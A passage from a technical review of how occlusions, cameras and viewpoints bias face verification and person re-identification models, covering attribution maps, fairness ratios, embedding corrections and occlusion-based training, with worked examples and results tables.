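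Different methods can produce conflicting maps for the same pair of faces. In one example from Lu and colleagues, CorrRISE and xFace highlighted the nose and beard, while xSSAB highlighted the eyebrows. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) describes maps from methods that cover parts of the image as too concentrated in the centre, and some of xSSAB's bright spots as unnatural. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that xFace's scores on similar tests sometimes fall to chance level.

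Replacing a face network's learned weights with random ones is a quick way to rule out the worst maps. When Lu and colleagues did this, CorrRISE's maps became meaningless, as they should. If a method still highlights the eyes and nose after the weights are randomized, its maps reflect where faces usually are. For maps that pass, a tester should compare a method that covers parts of the image with a gradient-based one, and be wary of any region that only one of them highlights.

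### How much of the map lies on the occluder

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2024), in *Fairness Under Cover*, turned xSSAB maps into a number. They call a pixel important if its contribution towards the decision is at least 60% of the strongest pixel's. Their Face Occlusion Impact Ratio (FOIR) is the share of important pixels that lie on the occluder:

FOIR = important pixels on the occluder / all important pixels

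The four networks combined two architectures (ResNet34 and the deeper ResNet50) with two training collections. BUPT-Balanced has 7,000 people from each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. BUPT-GlobalFace represents the groups in proportion to their shares of the world population. The test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs per group, with digital objects such as sunglasses, masks and carnival masks added to one image of each pair. There were two levels of occlusion, both from the 2022 competition. The lighter level added one object, and the heavier added one or two.

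For each network, the table gives the lowest and highest group averages and the p-value, which is the probability of differences at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

| Network and training data | Objects | FOIR, false non-matches | p | FOIR, false matches | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet34, balanced | One | 37.0–47.6% | < 0.001 | 24.1–27.8% | 0.17 |
| ResNet34, balanced | One or two | 50.4–56.5% | < 0.001 | 27.2–31.4% | 0.26 |
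| ResNet34, global | One | 37.3–46.1% | < 0.001 | 21.6–29.0% | 0.06 |
| ResNet34, global | One or two | 51.1–55.7% | 0.003 | 27.6–31.3% | 0.26 |
| ResNet50, balanced | One | 37.6–47.7% | < 0.001 | 23.2–28.6% | 0.26 |
| ResNet50, balanced | One or two | 48.3–54.6% | < 0.001 | 26.6–31.4% | 0.25 |
| ResNet50, global | One | 34.0–41.7% | < 0.001 | 18.5–25.7% | 0.08 |
| ResNet50, global | One or two | 45.9–49.6% | 0.03 | 24.3–28.5% | 0.42 |

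In false non-matches, the groups differed significantly in all eight settings, and African faces had the highest ratio in seven. None of the differences in false matches was significant, but there were fewer false matches to compare, so this is only weak evidence of equal treatment. With one object, the global ResNet34's spread was 7.4 points in false matches, close to its 8.8 points in false non-matches.

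African faces also lost the most accuracy in every setting, which Mamede and colleagues connect with these faces' higher ratio. The connection is weaker for the other groups. For the balanced ResNet34 with one object, Indian faces had the second-highest ratio in false non-matches (42.4%) but the smallest rise in FNMR, from 6% to 25%. Asian faces had the lowest ratio (37.0%), but their FNMR rose slightly more, from 12% to 33%.

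The false match rate rose too, for example from 8% to 16% for African faces with the same network and one object. NIST had found it flat or slightly lower when only one image was masked. Mamede and colleagues chose a threshold that balanced accuracy against differences between groups. They don't make clear whether they used the same threshold for the covered pairs, and a lower one would explain the rise.

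### Why some fairness ratios improved

Several fairness measures improved when Mamede and colleagues added occluders, even though the gaps between groups grew. One of these measures, the skewed error ratio, is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest, so a value of 1 means all groups have the same error rate.

| Balanced ResNet34 | African faces, error | Caucasian faces, error | Gap | Ratio |
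| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No occluder | 7.5% | 4.8% | 2.7 points | 1.56 |
| One object | 24.1% | 18.7% | 5.4 points | 1.29 |
| One or two objects | 27.7% | 23.6% | 4.1 points | 1.17 |

The ratio equals the gap divided by the lowest error rate, plus 1. Between the first row and the last, the gap grew by half, but the lowest error rate grew almost fivefold, so the ratio fell. African faces had 27 more errors per 1,000 comparisons than Caucasian faces in the first row and 41 more in the last.

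Two other measures that divide by the size of the error rates also improved, while measures based on differences got worse. Mamede and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the general rise in errors. A report on fairness under occlusion should therefore print each group's error rates, so that readers can calculate both the gap and the ratio.

### What a ratio of 45% means

If 90 of a map's 200 important pixels lie on a mask, the FOIR is 90/200, or 45%. If the mask covers 45% of the image, pixels scattered at random would give the same ratio. If it covers 30%, the mask has 1.5 times as many important pixels as random scatter would give, and if it covers 60%, it has three-quarters as many. Mamede and colleagues don't adjust for area. Their ratios for false non-matches were higher at the heavier level of occlusion in every group. But that level adds a second object, which covers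 more of the face, so some of the rise would occur even if the important pixels were scattered at random.

Area is still a crude baseline, because important pixels cluster in the middle of the face whether or not something covers it. A better comparison uses the same photograph without the mask and counts the important pixels in the region the mask would cover. If that region contains 60% of the important pixels without the mask and 45% with it, the mask reduced the region's share.

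The 60% cut can also distort the ratio because it depends only on the strongest pixel. Suppose that pixel has a value of 10, so every pixel of at least 6 counts as important, and the ratio is 45%. If one pixel at the edge of the mask rises to 20, the cut moves to 12, that pixel becomes the only important one, and the ratio jumps to 100%. The slight blur that xSSAB applies makes such extremes less likely, but it is safer to report the ratio at several cuts, or to add up all the attribution on the mask instead of counting pixels.

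Even a ratio well above the baseline doesn't prove that the network encoded the mask. Suppose one number in the embedding describes the mouth, and the mask reduces it to zero without adding anything else. The product for that number is then zero, which is below its share of the threshold, so xSSAB treats it as an argument against a match. The software traces that argument back to the pixels where the mouth would be, which the mask now covers. The map therefore highlights the mask, even though the only problem is that the mouth is missing.

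This may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of error. In a false non-match, the map shows what counted against a match, including missing evidence. In a false match, it shows what counted towards one, and a mask on one face has no counterpart on the other. Pairs of strangers in matching masks would be a more informative test, because missing evidence can't easily explain why the map marks two masks as similar. Mamede and colleagues tested only pairs with one covered image.

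### Which regions matter for which person

An average map can hide large differences between people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues made gradient-based maps from the early layers of their nine face models and used software to assign each pixel to one of 19 regions, such as nose, hair, glasses or background. They give figures for ten of their 1,000 people, using the most influential 1% of pixels and averaging over the models.

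| Region | Lowest share among the ten people | Highest share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nose | 17.6% | 25.1% |
| Hair | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Background | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Glasses | 0% | 15.0% |

The differences between photographs of one person were even larger. For the first of the ten people, the background's share averaged 5.7% but ranged from 0.3% to 28.2%, and the nose's share ranged from 4.3% to 44.0%. Someone could use one photograph of this person to argue that the models rely on the background and another to argue that they ignore it.

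The cut-off also affects what an attribution map shows. In one photograph, more than 88% of the pixels above a cut-off of 0.5 were on the nose. With a lower cut-off, thousands of other pixels appeared, each about a tenth as strong as the strongest. Hair and background took up a larger share of the full maps than of the top 1%. The choice of layer also changed the result. In one model, hair had 7.1% of the positive attribution in one layer and 12.2% in the next one examined.

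Borsukiewicz and colleagues also scored the overlap between whole maps from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). In the six models for which they give figures, the overlap averaged between 0.20 and 0.57 for maps of the same person, depending on the model and layer, and between 0.04 and 0.13 for maps of different people. They take this as evidence that models recognise each person by a particular pattern of regions. Part of the difference may come from the software aligning each person's photographs to a reference photograph of that person. Faces of different people may have lined up less well, which would reduce the overlap regardless of which regions the models relied on.

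The individual figures are most useful for choosing whom to test. If glasses account for 15% of the strongest pixels in one person's map and almost none in most others, removing everybody's glasses and averaging the change in score could miss the effect. The tester should look separately at the people whose maps highlight their glasses.

### What the Mask-up maps add

In *Mask-up*, Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2024) used Grad-CAM to study why masks cause errors in face searches. Each search compared a digitally masked photograph of a celebrity with four unmasked photographs, two of the same person and two of other people of the same gender and race. VGG-Face, an openly available face model, succeeded in 74% to 78% of searches, depending on the mask.

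Jaiswal and colleagues compared the attribution map of each masked photograph with the maps of the same photograph without the mask and the image the model returned. The mask moved the highlighted region in all the examples. When the search succeeded, the masked and unmasked maps still overlapped around the eyes. When it failed, either the mask covered the regions where the maps might have overlapped, such as the bridge of the nose, or the highlighted region had moved away from those regions.

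Jaiswal and colleagues call this a hypothesis about why the models fail. It fits the case described earlier, in which something covers the one region a model depends on. But a map has to move if the mask hides what it used to highlight, so the movement alone is weak evidence that the model encodes the mask. They say the pattern holds for other models and a large set of images, but they show only examples and give no counts. A stronger test would measure the overlap in every search and check whether low overlap predicts failure.

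*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to summarise attribution maps across a whole dataset. The method divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over all images. It does this for the model under test, a model trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict the suspected cue. If the tested model's ranking is similar to the cue model's, and more similar than the balanced model's is, the tested model may be using the cue. The experiments used classifiers, for tasks such as predicting hair colour from photographs in which hair colour was correlated with gender, so the method would need adapting for a face matcher. Achara and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

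### A better-looking map can leave behaviour unchanged

Developers sometimes use explanation-guided learning to train a model to produce better attribution maps, for example by penalising attribution outside the face. The training seems to have worked if the new maps highlight eyes and noses instead of masks. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this training also changes what a model relies on.

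In one study, researchers pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the item. They added a shortcut, which was either a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut indicated the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images. Two of the training methods constrained the attribution map, either by penalising attribution outside the clothing or by aligning the map with the clothing's outline. Another did not constrain the map but trained the network on additional images that showed only the clothing.

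Constraining the map increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer indicated the answer, constraining the map improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, while training on the clothing alone improved it by up to 4.8 points. To see what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on images with only the clothing and images with only the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone gave the most reliable shift towards the clothing, mainly for squares and backgrounds, which the software could cut away. A colour cast also tints the clothing, so cutting away the background doesn't remove it.

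In one case, a combination of methods improved the network's accuracy without the shortcut, made it rely more on the clothing and made its maps look better. But the maps became worse at predicting which pixels would change the network's output. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour had. The original network's maps looked worse but could be more accurate, because they highlighted the coloured square that the network was using.

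The images were artificial and the networks weren't face matchers, so the size of these effects may not carry over. But the study does show that a cleaner map alone doesn't prove a supplier has fixed a matcher. The supplier should also show that the mask affects the scores less than before.

### Pairing each map with an intervention

For every region that a map highlights, there is usually an edit that separates reliance on a cue from a harmless explanation.

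| The map highlights | Harmless explanation | Intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mask in a rejected genuine pair | The mask hides the mouth and nose | Change the mask's colour and keep its outline |
| Both masks in a false match | The visible parts of the faces are alike, and a coarse map spills over | Give one face a mask of another colour with the same outline |
| Glasses | The eyes behind them matter | Change the frames and leave the eyes visible |
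| Hair | The forehead beside it matters | Photograph the person with a different hairstyle and the same forehead visible |
| Background | The map is too coarse to follow the edge of the face | Replace the background, with a paste onto the original one as a control |

The tester should also make the same edit in cases where the map doesn't highlight the region. Suppose a matcher wrongly rejects 200 genuine pairs with blue masks, and the maps highlight the mask in 150 of them. The tester recolours all 200 masks white. If only 6 of the 150 pairs now match, colour explains few of the rejections, and most of the others probably come from the hidden mouth and nose. If 90 of the 150 match (60%) but only 5 of the other 50 do (10%), colour matters and the maps helped to find the pairs it affects. If 90 of the 150 and 30 of the other 50 match (60% of each group), colour still matters, but the tester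 would have learned this without the maps.

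## Finding and subtracting camera and viewpoint traces in embeddings

A tester can recolour a mask in a photograph, but can't easily make an image from the lobby look as if the car park camera had taken it. Checking the embeddings for traces of the camera is easier, because the operator usually knows which camera took each image. If the tester can identify the camera from the embeddings, a simple subtraction can sometimes remove much of the trace.

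### Predicting the camera from the embedding

The first method is to train a small classifier on the embeddings while leaving the network unchanged. The tester labels each embedding with its camera, viewpoint or occluder, trains the classifier on half of the people and tests it on the other half. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and picks the label with the highest total. If its accuracy is clearly better than chance, the embeddings contain information about the camera, viewpoint or occluder. The two halves must contain different people, because otherwise the classifier could learn which camera filmed each person and predict the camera from the person's identity.

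Iodice and Mikolajczyk (2019) ran this test on a standard re-ID network in *Person Re-identification with Bias-controlled Adversarial Training*. They then repeated each search without the other people who shared the query's label, to see how much those people had affected the ranking. In CropCUHK03, both the query and gallery images are partial.

| Label | Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Guessing | Rank-1, full gallery | Rank-1, without strangers sharing the label |
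| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front or side view | CUHK03 | 78% | 50% | 60.7% | 63.5% |
| Camera (six) | Market-1501 | 44% | 17% | 87.0% | 88.6% |
| Upper, middle or lower body | CropCUHK03 | 56% | 33% | 39.6% | 60.5% |

Removing strangers makes any search easier, so removing them at random would also have produced some of each gain. That can hardly explain the 21-point gain on CropCUHK03, since removing about half of the strangers from CUHK03 gained only 3 points. When a query shows only someone's legs, the network evidently tends to return other people's legs. The view label in CUHK03 is harder to interpret because the front and side views came from different cameras, so the classifier may have detected the camera instead of the view.

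Metz and colleagues trained similar classifiers on the embeddings of their four body networks. The classifiers could predict a person's gender, whether the person was walking towards the camera or across its view, and which of three datasets the image came from. The more accurate networks tended to retain more information about gender and viewpoint. But for the viewpoint test, Metz and colleagues split the images at random rather than by person, so neighbouring frames of one walk could end up in both halves, which makes the task easier. The dataset result is also hard to interpret, because the datasets differ in cameras and image quality but also in where and when people were filmed, and so probably in what they wore.

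### Clustering and normalised mutual information

The second method doesn't train a classifier. The tester lets software sort the embeddings into clusters of similar images and measures how well the clusters match the camera labels. The usual measure is normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if the clusters and the labels are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. One common version is

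NMI = 2 × I / (H₁ + H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the clusters and the camera labels. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally common cameras have an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally common clusters have 2. The mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which knowing an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its camera.

Suppose two cameras each photograph Anna ten times and Beth ten times.

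| How the software groups the 40 images | NMI with cameras | NMI with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cluster per person | 0 | 1 |
| One cluster per camera | 1 | 0 |
| Four clusters, one per person and camera | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the last row, each cluster contains images of one person from one camera. The mutual information between clusters and cameras is 1 bit, so the NMI is 2 × 1/(2 + 1), or 0.67.

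Even a perfect model can have normalized mutual information (NMI) above zero between its clusters and the cameras. If Anna passed only the lobby camera and Beth only the one in the car park, sorting the images by person would also sort them by camera. A tester therefore needs the NMI between the true identities and the cameras as a baseline.

### How much camera information re-ID models retain

In *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, Song, Park and Lee (2025) measured this for seven models on several datasets. The table shows the NMI with cameras, multiplied by 100, for five models trained on MSMT17. The MSMT17 column uses images of people who weren't in the training data. The models weren't trained on the other three datasets, and PersonX is computer-generated.

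| Model | Training labels | MSMT17 | Market-1501 | CUHK03-NP | PersonX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC | None | 32.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 20.6 |
| TransReID-SSL | None | 27.1 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 12.5 |
| PPLR-CAM | Cameras | 26.7 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| TransReID | People and cameras | 23.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| SOLIDER | People | 21.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| True identities (baseline) | – | 19.2 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

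Every model is above the baseline on every dataset. The models that learned without identity labels are furthest above it on MSMT17, even though they trained on that dataset.

Song and colleagues conclude that camera bias becomes more pronounced on unfamiliar data. The table only partly supports this. Compared with MSMT17, all five models are further above the baseline on PersonX, but three are closer to it on Market-1501. The datasets also have different numbers of cameras, which makes their NMI values hard to compare. The effect of correcting for the camera is better evidence for the conclusion.

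### Subtracting the camera's mean

If a camera shifts everyone's embedding in roughly the same way, the average embedding from that camera should reveal the shift. Song and colleagues calculate the mean *m* and the standard deviation *σ* of each number in the embedding, separately for each camera. They then correct each embedding *f* using the values for its own camera:

corrected *f* = (*f* − *m*) / *σ*

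The correction needs camera labels but no identity labels, and the network requires no further training.

For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers. The lobby camera's embeddings have a mean of (2, 6) and standard deviations of (1, 2), and the car park camera's have a mean of (6, 2) and standard deviations of (2, 1).

| Image | Original embedding | Corrected embedding |
| --- | --- | --- |
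| Anna, lobby | (3, 8) | (1, 1) |
| Beth, lobby | (1, 7) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Anna, car park | (8, 2.5) | (1, 0.5) |

Before the correction, Anna's lobby image has a similarity of 0.98 to Beth's lobby image but only 0.61 to Anna's car park image. After the correction, its similarity is −0.32 to Beth's lobby image and 0.95 to Anna's car park image.

The next table shows the mean average precision (mAP) of the same five models before and after the correction.

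| Model | MSMT17 | Market-1501 | CUHK03-NP | PersonX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC | 29.8 → 32.2 | 22.5 → 30.0 | 8.4 → 13.5 | 24.7 → 36.8 |
| TransReID-SSL | 49.5 → 53.0 | 53.6 → 62.3 | 27.2 → 35.7 | 45.4 → 59.6 |
| PPLR-CAM | 42.2 → 41.3 | 28.4 → 34.5 | 12.0 → 16.2 | 31.0 → 39.6 |
| TransReID | 67.8 → 66.7 | 43.1 → 52.5 | 29.9 → 34.5 | 57.7 → 65.8 |
| SOLIDER | 77.1 → 77.0 | 72.4 → 79.2 | 53.9 → 58.7 | 55.4 → 63.4 |

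On unfamiliar data, these five models gained between 4 and 14 points. On MSMT17, the two trained without labels gained 2 to 4 points, and the other three lost up to 1 point. An operator who installs a purchased re-ID model on new cameras is using it on unfamiliar data.

However, an operator may see smaller gains than these. Iodice and Mikolajczyk point out that standard re-ID scoring ignores correct images from the query's own camera but keeps that camera's images of other people. A preference for images from the same camera can therefore only lower the score. In a real search, that preference would sometimes help find the right person.

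The correction can also help during training. CC learns without identity labels by clustering the training images and treating each cluster as one person. Early in training, about 80% of its clusters contained images from only one camera. Song and colleagues raised CC's mAP on MSMT17 from 29.8% to 44.6% by correcting the embeddings before clustering, and to 49.1% by also discarding the single-camera clusters.

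### Which numbers carry the camera, and what else they carry

Song and colleagues found that the camera's effect on one 384-number embedding was concentrated in a small part of it. They ranked the numbers by how much their averages differed between cameras. Subtracting the camera means from only the top 50 gave about half of the total gain, while subtracting them from the bottom 50 gave almost none. Changing cameras also shifted the most sensitive numbers in similar directions for different people, so the same subtraction can work for everyone. Two other models showed the same pattern.

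Most of the benefit comes from subtracting each camera's mean. For TransReID-SSL on CUHK03-NP, this step alone raised the mAP from 27.2% to 34.7%, and also dividing by the standard deviation brought it to 35.7%. Using one mean and one standard deviation for all cameras gave only 28.8%, so the gain depends mostly on treating each camera separately.

The same correction works for body angle. Song and colleagues used software to sort 4,387 Market-1501 images into front, back and side views, then calculated the means by angle, by camera or by both.

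| Groups used for the correction | mAP | Rank-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.3% | 76.0% |
| Angle | 75.0% | 81.1% |
| Camera | 76.2% | 84.1% |
| Angle and camera | 80.5% | 87.2% |

The camera and viewpoint corrections overlap because cameras differ in the angles they record, but neither replaces the other. When all the images were front views, the camera correction still raised the mAP from 84.1% to 91.1%, so the camera trace includes more than viewpoint. Some of it may be image quality, since grouping images by brightness, sharpness or size also improved the results, and darkening an image shifted different people's embeddings in somewhat similar directions.

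### Removing the directions with the most variation

Metz and colleagues tried a correction that needs no camera labels. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of embeddings varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Engineers normally keep the first directions and discard the last, but Metz and colleagues discarded the first and kept the last. They reasoned that most of the variation probably comes from something many people share, while the details that identify one person account for little.

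Accuracy improved in nearly every comparison even when nothing was discarded. For example, the mAP of Swin-BIDDS on HumanID rose from 0.225 to 0.257. Rotating embeddings doesn't change the cosines between them, so if the scores were cosines, this gain probably came from subtracting the overall mean, a standard step in PCA.

To decide how many directions to remove, Metz and colleagues averaged each person's gallery embeddings into a template. They removed the directions one at a time, starting with the largest, and kept the version in which gallery images best matched the templates. This choice did not use the queries, so an operator could make it the same way. On DeepChange, rank-1 accuracy rose by nearly 90% relative to the original embeddings for some models. On HumanID, the largest gain was 10%, and one model did not improve. Weaker models generally benefited more.

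In a related experiment, where the queries did help to choose the directions, removing the first directions also let the networks accept more genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1% on all three datasets. Removing too many made the results worse. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell somewhat, so overall separation was slightly worse even though results at the top of the list improved. Metz and colleagues didn't test what the discarded directions contained. It may have been viewpoint, gender or clothing. The tester could find out by retraining the classifiers on the reduced embeddings.

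### Camera traces in general image encoders

Some re-ID models build on general image encoders such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 encoders for traces of the camera. Photographers use different cameras for different subjects, so a classifier might identify the camera from the subject. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95% of each photograph. Classifiers using embeddings from any of the CLIP-like encoders still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers.

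Stojnić and colleagues, who traced this sensitivity to links between subjects and image processing in the training data, tested two remedies in a follow-up paper. One added stronger colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur to the training images. The other kept the trained network unchanged and added a single linear layer after it, which learned to make the JPEG compression setting hard to predict from the embedding. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects. Each "gap" comes from their two-condition test, and a smaller gap means the trace interferes less with recognition.

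| Remedy | JPEG setting predicted (guessing: 17%) | Manufacturer predicted (guessing: 11%) | JPEG gap | Camera gap | Object accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 78.2% |
| Stronger image changes | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 77.3% |
| Linear layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | 76.5% |

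The linear layer also reduced the camera gap, although it had learned only from JPEG settings. This could help an operator without camera labels, because anyone can recompress images and label them with the settings used. But nobody seems to have tried it on a re-ID model. The stronger image changes would be risky there, because greyscale conversion and colour changes would also teach a network to ignore clothing colour, a useful cue in short-term tracking.

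The table also shows that information in an embedding doesn't always affect the decision. With both remedies, a classifier could still predict the JPEG setting well above chance, yet the setting changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. Similarly, Iodice and Mikolajczyk's classifier was most accurate on front and side views, but strangers showing the same body part did far more damage to the ranking. The glasses that Terhörst and colleagues detected in face embeddings may not affect recognition either. A classifier can find cues that might affect the decision, but a test that changes the cue is still needed to show that it does.

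### When subtraction removes part of the person

Bhattacharya, Murtaza and colleagues (2025), in *DART³*, describe the assumption behind the camera correction as a formula. If *z* is the embedding that an unbiased system would produce, the camera multiplies it by a scale α and adds a shift β:

*f* = α*z* + β

The camera's mean is then αμ + β and its standard deviation is ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unbiased embeddings. Putting these into the correction gives

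(α*z* + β − αμ − β) / (ασ) = (*z* − μ) / σ

The camera's scale and shift cancel out, but μ, the average of the people this camera recorded, remains. If all cameras record a similar mix of people, μ is about the same everywhere and does no harm. If one camera covers the staff entrance of a hospital and another the public entrance, the first camera's mean includes whatever the nurses have in common, and the correction removes it. In the extreme case where a camera has recorded only Anna, its mean is her average embedding, and subtracting it leaves only the differences between her photographs.

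Small samples create the same problem, because a handful of images may show only one or two people. On Market-1501, Song and colleagues found that the correction lowered accuracy when they estimated the means from five images per camera. It helped with more than 25 images, and the gains began to level off beyond 100. An operator who also wants separate means for three body angles would need that many images for each angle at each camera. Images of many different people are better than many images of the same person.

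Bhattacharya and colleagues also object that a camera's effect changes over time. For example, a camera facing a window produces different images at noon and at dusk. They therefore start from the camera's mean and standard deviation and adjust both with each new batch of images. In one of their examples, the fixed correction reduced the influence of the background, but the system still returned the wrong person.

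The correction may still be needed with better training data. Song and colleagues trained a model on PersonX, where every person has the same number of images from every camera, and the correction still raised its mAP on Market-1501 from 12.7% to 18.8%. Forcing a network to discard the traces can lower accuracy. When Iodice and Mikolajczyk trained against viewpoint so strongly that their classifier could only guess it, rank-1 accuracy on CUHK03 fell from 60.7% to 26.5%. With a much milder penalty, it rose instead to 62.5%.

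### Would this work for masks and other occluders?

Neither Song and colleagues nor Metz and colleagues report how well their corrections work on covered images. In the closest work on faces, *Self-restrained Triplet Loss for Accurate Masked Face Recognition* (2021), Boutros, Damer and colleagues trained a small additional model to make a masked face's embedding resemble embeddings of the same person without a mask. It improved recognition in most of their experiments, which covered three face models and both real and digital masks. Because they used a trained model instead of subtraction, their results don't show whether masks shift everyone's embedding in the same direction. For partial images, Iodice and Mikolajczyk's mild penalty on body-part information raised rank-1 accuracy on CropCUHK03 only from 39.6% to 40.6%. No published test of subtracting an occluder's mean embedding has been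 found.

Such a test would be easy to run with digital masks. The tester starts with one photograph of each of a few hundred people, adds the same blue mask to every photograph, computes embeddings with and without the mask, and scales them all to length 1. Subtracting each person's uncovered embedding from the masked one and averaging the differences gives the mask's shift, *d*. The identities largely cancel because both embeddings in a pair come from the same photograph. The tester then subtracts *d* from the embeddings of other people in blue masks and repeats the four conditions of the face-matching test. Scores for uncovered pairs don't change, so the threshold can stay the same.

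In the earlier toy model, with an occluder weight of 0.5, the subtraction works perfectly. It lowers the score of two strangers in the same mask from 0.50 to 0 and raises that of a genuine pair with one covered image from 0.71 to 1. But Song, Gong and colleagues found that an occluder's effect on the embedding varies from face to face. If the mask parts of two people's embeddings have a cosine of only 0.5, the subtraction still lowers the strangers' score from 0.25 to 0, but it raises the genuine pair's score to only 0.82.

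Real results will be worse, because subtraction can't restore the hidden mouth and nose. It can lower the average similarity score between masked strangers, but the scores may still be more spread out than usual, which alone can produce many false matches. The test should therefore include two controls, one that subtracts a random vector as long as *d* and one that subtracts the black-mask shift from faces in blue masks. Suppose the false match rate (FMR) is 0.1% without masks and 3% when both faces wear blue masks. If the FMR falls to 1% after subtracting the blue-mask shift and to 2% after subtracting the black-mask shift, but stays at 3% after subtracting the random vector, the mask was raising the scores, and part of its effect was specific to its colour. The remaining excess over 0.1% could come from missing information or from mask traces that differ between people.

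In re-ID, obstacles are often correlated with cameras. If a parked car appears in front of people at only one camera, the average embedding of people behind the car also contains that camera's trace. The tester should compare covered and uncovered images from the same camera, or paste the car into images from every camera. The method is unlikely to work for occlusion by other pedestrians, because each passer-by shifts the embedding towards a different person, leaving no common shift to subtract.

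## Training models to use whatever parts are visible

Subtracting an obstacle's average trace corrects the embedding but leaves the network unchanged. A developer who can retrain the network can add obstacles to the training images, so that the network learns from many incomplete views of each person. The developer can also hide the region that the network depends on most, so that only other regions can lower the loss, or train the system to compare only the parts visible in both images. In published tests, all of these methods improved accuracy on covered images, but accuracy can rise even if the network still matches strangers by their masks or jackets.

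### Adding obstacles to the training images

The simplest method, random erasing, fills a random rectangle of a training image with noise and keeps the person's label. If the rectangle hides the person's legs, the network can lower its loss only by recognising them from the rest of the picture. But real obstacles differ from these rectangles in appearance and position. A parked car, for example, hides the lower body, and a network may encode its wheels and windows.

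Tan, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Occluded Person Re-Identification via Saliency-Guided Patch Transfer*, therefore take their obstacles from the training images. Their method, SPT, puts one person in the place of another. If a training image shows Beth behind a car, SPT removes the visible part of Beth and fills the gap with the corresponding part of a photograph of Anna, so that the car now hides Anna's legs. It works as follows:

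1. An added layer in a vision transformer scores each image patch from 0 to 1 for its use in identification. The layer learns from identity labels and a budget term that controls how many patches it keeps (30% for Occluded-Duke).
2. The high-scoring patches count as the person and the rest as background or obstacle.
3. For each person, the software looks for a suitable gap in another image. It divides the number of gap patches that the person would fill by the size of the gap, and the result must be at least 0.5.
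4. The software shifts the person's outline sideways and records the best fit. People of similar size fit well at some position, so this step favours pairs at the same scale.
5. The software combines such pairs with a set probability (0.2 worked best) and labels the result with the name of the person it pasted in.

SPT divides the overlap by the size of the gap, which favours pairs that hide more of the person. Suppose Anna covers 40 patches and would fill 20 patches of a 25-patch gap or 30 patches of a 40-patch gap. The smaller gap scores higher on SPT's measure (20/25 against 30/40), and it hides half of Anna instead of a quarter. The usual overlap measure divides by all the patches that either outline covers, so the larger gap would score higher (30/50 against 20/45).

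Some of Beth may remain in the picture, such as an arm or a bag. A standard loss would treat Beth as a wrong answer and train the network to disregard those features, which it needs for recognising her in other images. SPT leaves her out of the calculation:

loss = −log(e^s(Anna) / sum of e^s(n) over everyone except Beth)

Here s(n) is the image's score against person n's prototype. If the scores are 2 for Anna, 1.5 for Beth and 0 for one other person, leaving Beth out lowers the loss from 0.55 to 0.13, so the parts of Beth that remain in the image cause a much smaller correction.

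In *DPM++*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2026) repeated the original SPT experiment with a stronger encoder based on CLIP. The table shows both sets of results on Occluded-Duke.

| Training | Standard encoder, rank-1 | mAP | CLIP encoder, rank-1 | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without SPT | 60.7% | 53.0% | 71.2% | 63.2% |
| SPT, random pairs | 65.3% | 55.8% | 71.1% | 63.4% |
| SPT, pairs chosen by overlap | 66.6% | 56.5% | 73.3% | 65.2% |
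| SPT, overlap and sideways shift | 68.6% | 57.4% | 75.2% | 65.9% |

With the CLIP encoder, random pairs improved results very little, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing pairs that fit. Results also depended on the settings. When Tan, Xia and colleagues kept 40% of the patches instead of 30%, rank-1 accuracy with the standard encoder fell from 68.6% to 64.1%. They made these comparisons on the test benchmark itself, so the gain at another site could be smaller.

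Adding SPT to DPM, an earlier model from the same group, raised rank-1 accuracy on Occluded-Duke from 71.4% to 74.7%. It made little difference on uncovered images, with rank-1 on Market-1501 staying at 95.5% and mAP falling from 89.7% to 89.4%.

SPT also places Anna in Beth's surroundings while keeping Anna's label. This should weaken any link between a person and a background, but the accuracy figures don't show whether it does.

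### When artificial obstacles become a cue

Using only a few obstacles in training can create a new shortcut. Suppose a developer has four images of each of 700 people, pastes one of five obstacles at random onto each image, and uses the same edited images throughout training. By chance, five or six people will have the same obstacle in all four images, so the model can use the obstacle to help predict their names. Choosing a new obstacle at random each time an image is used breaks this link.

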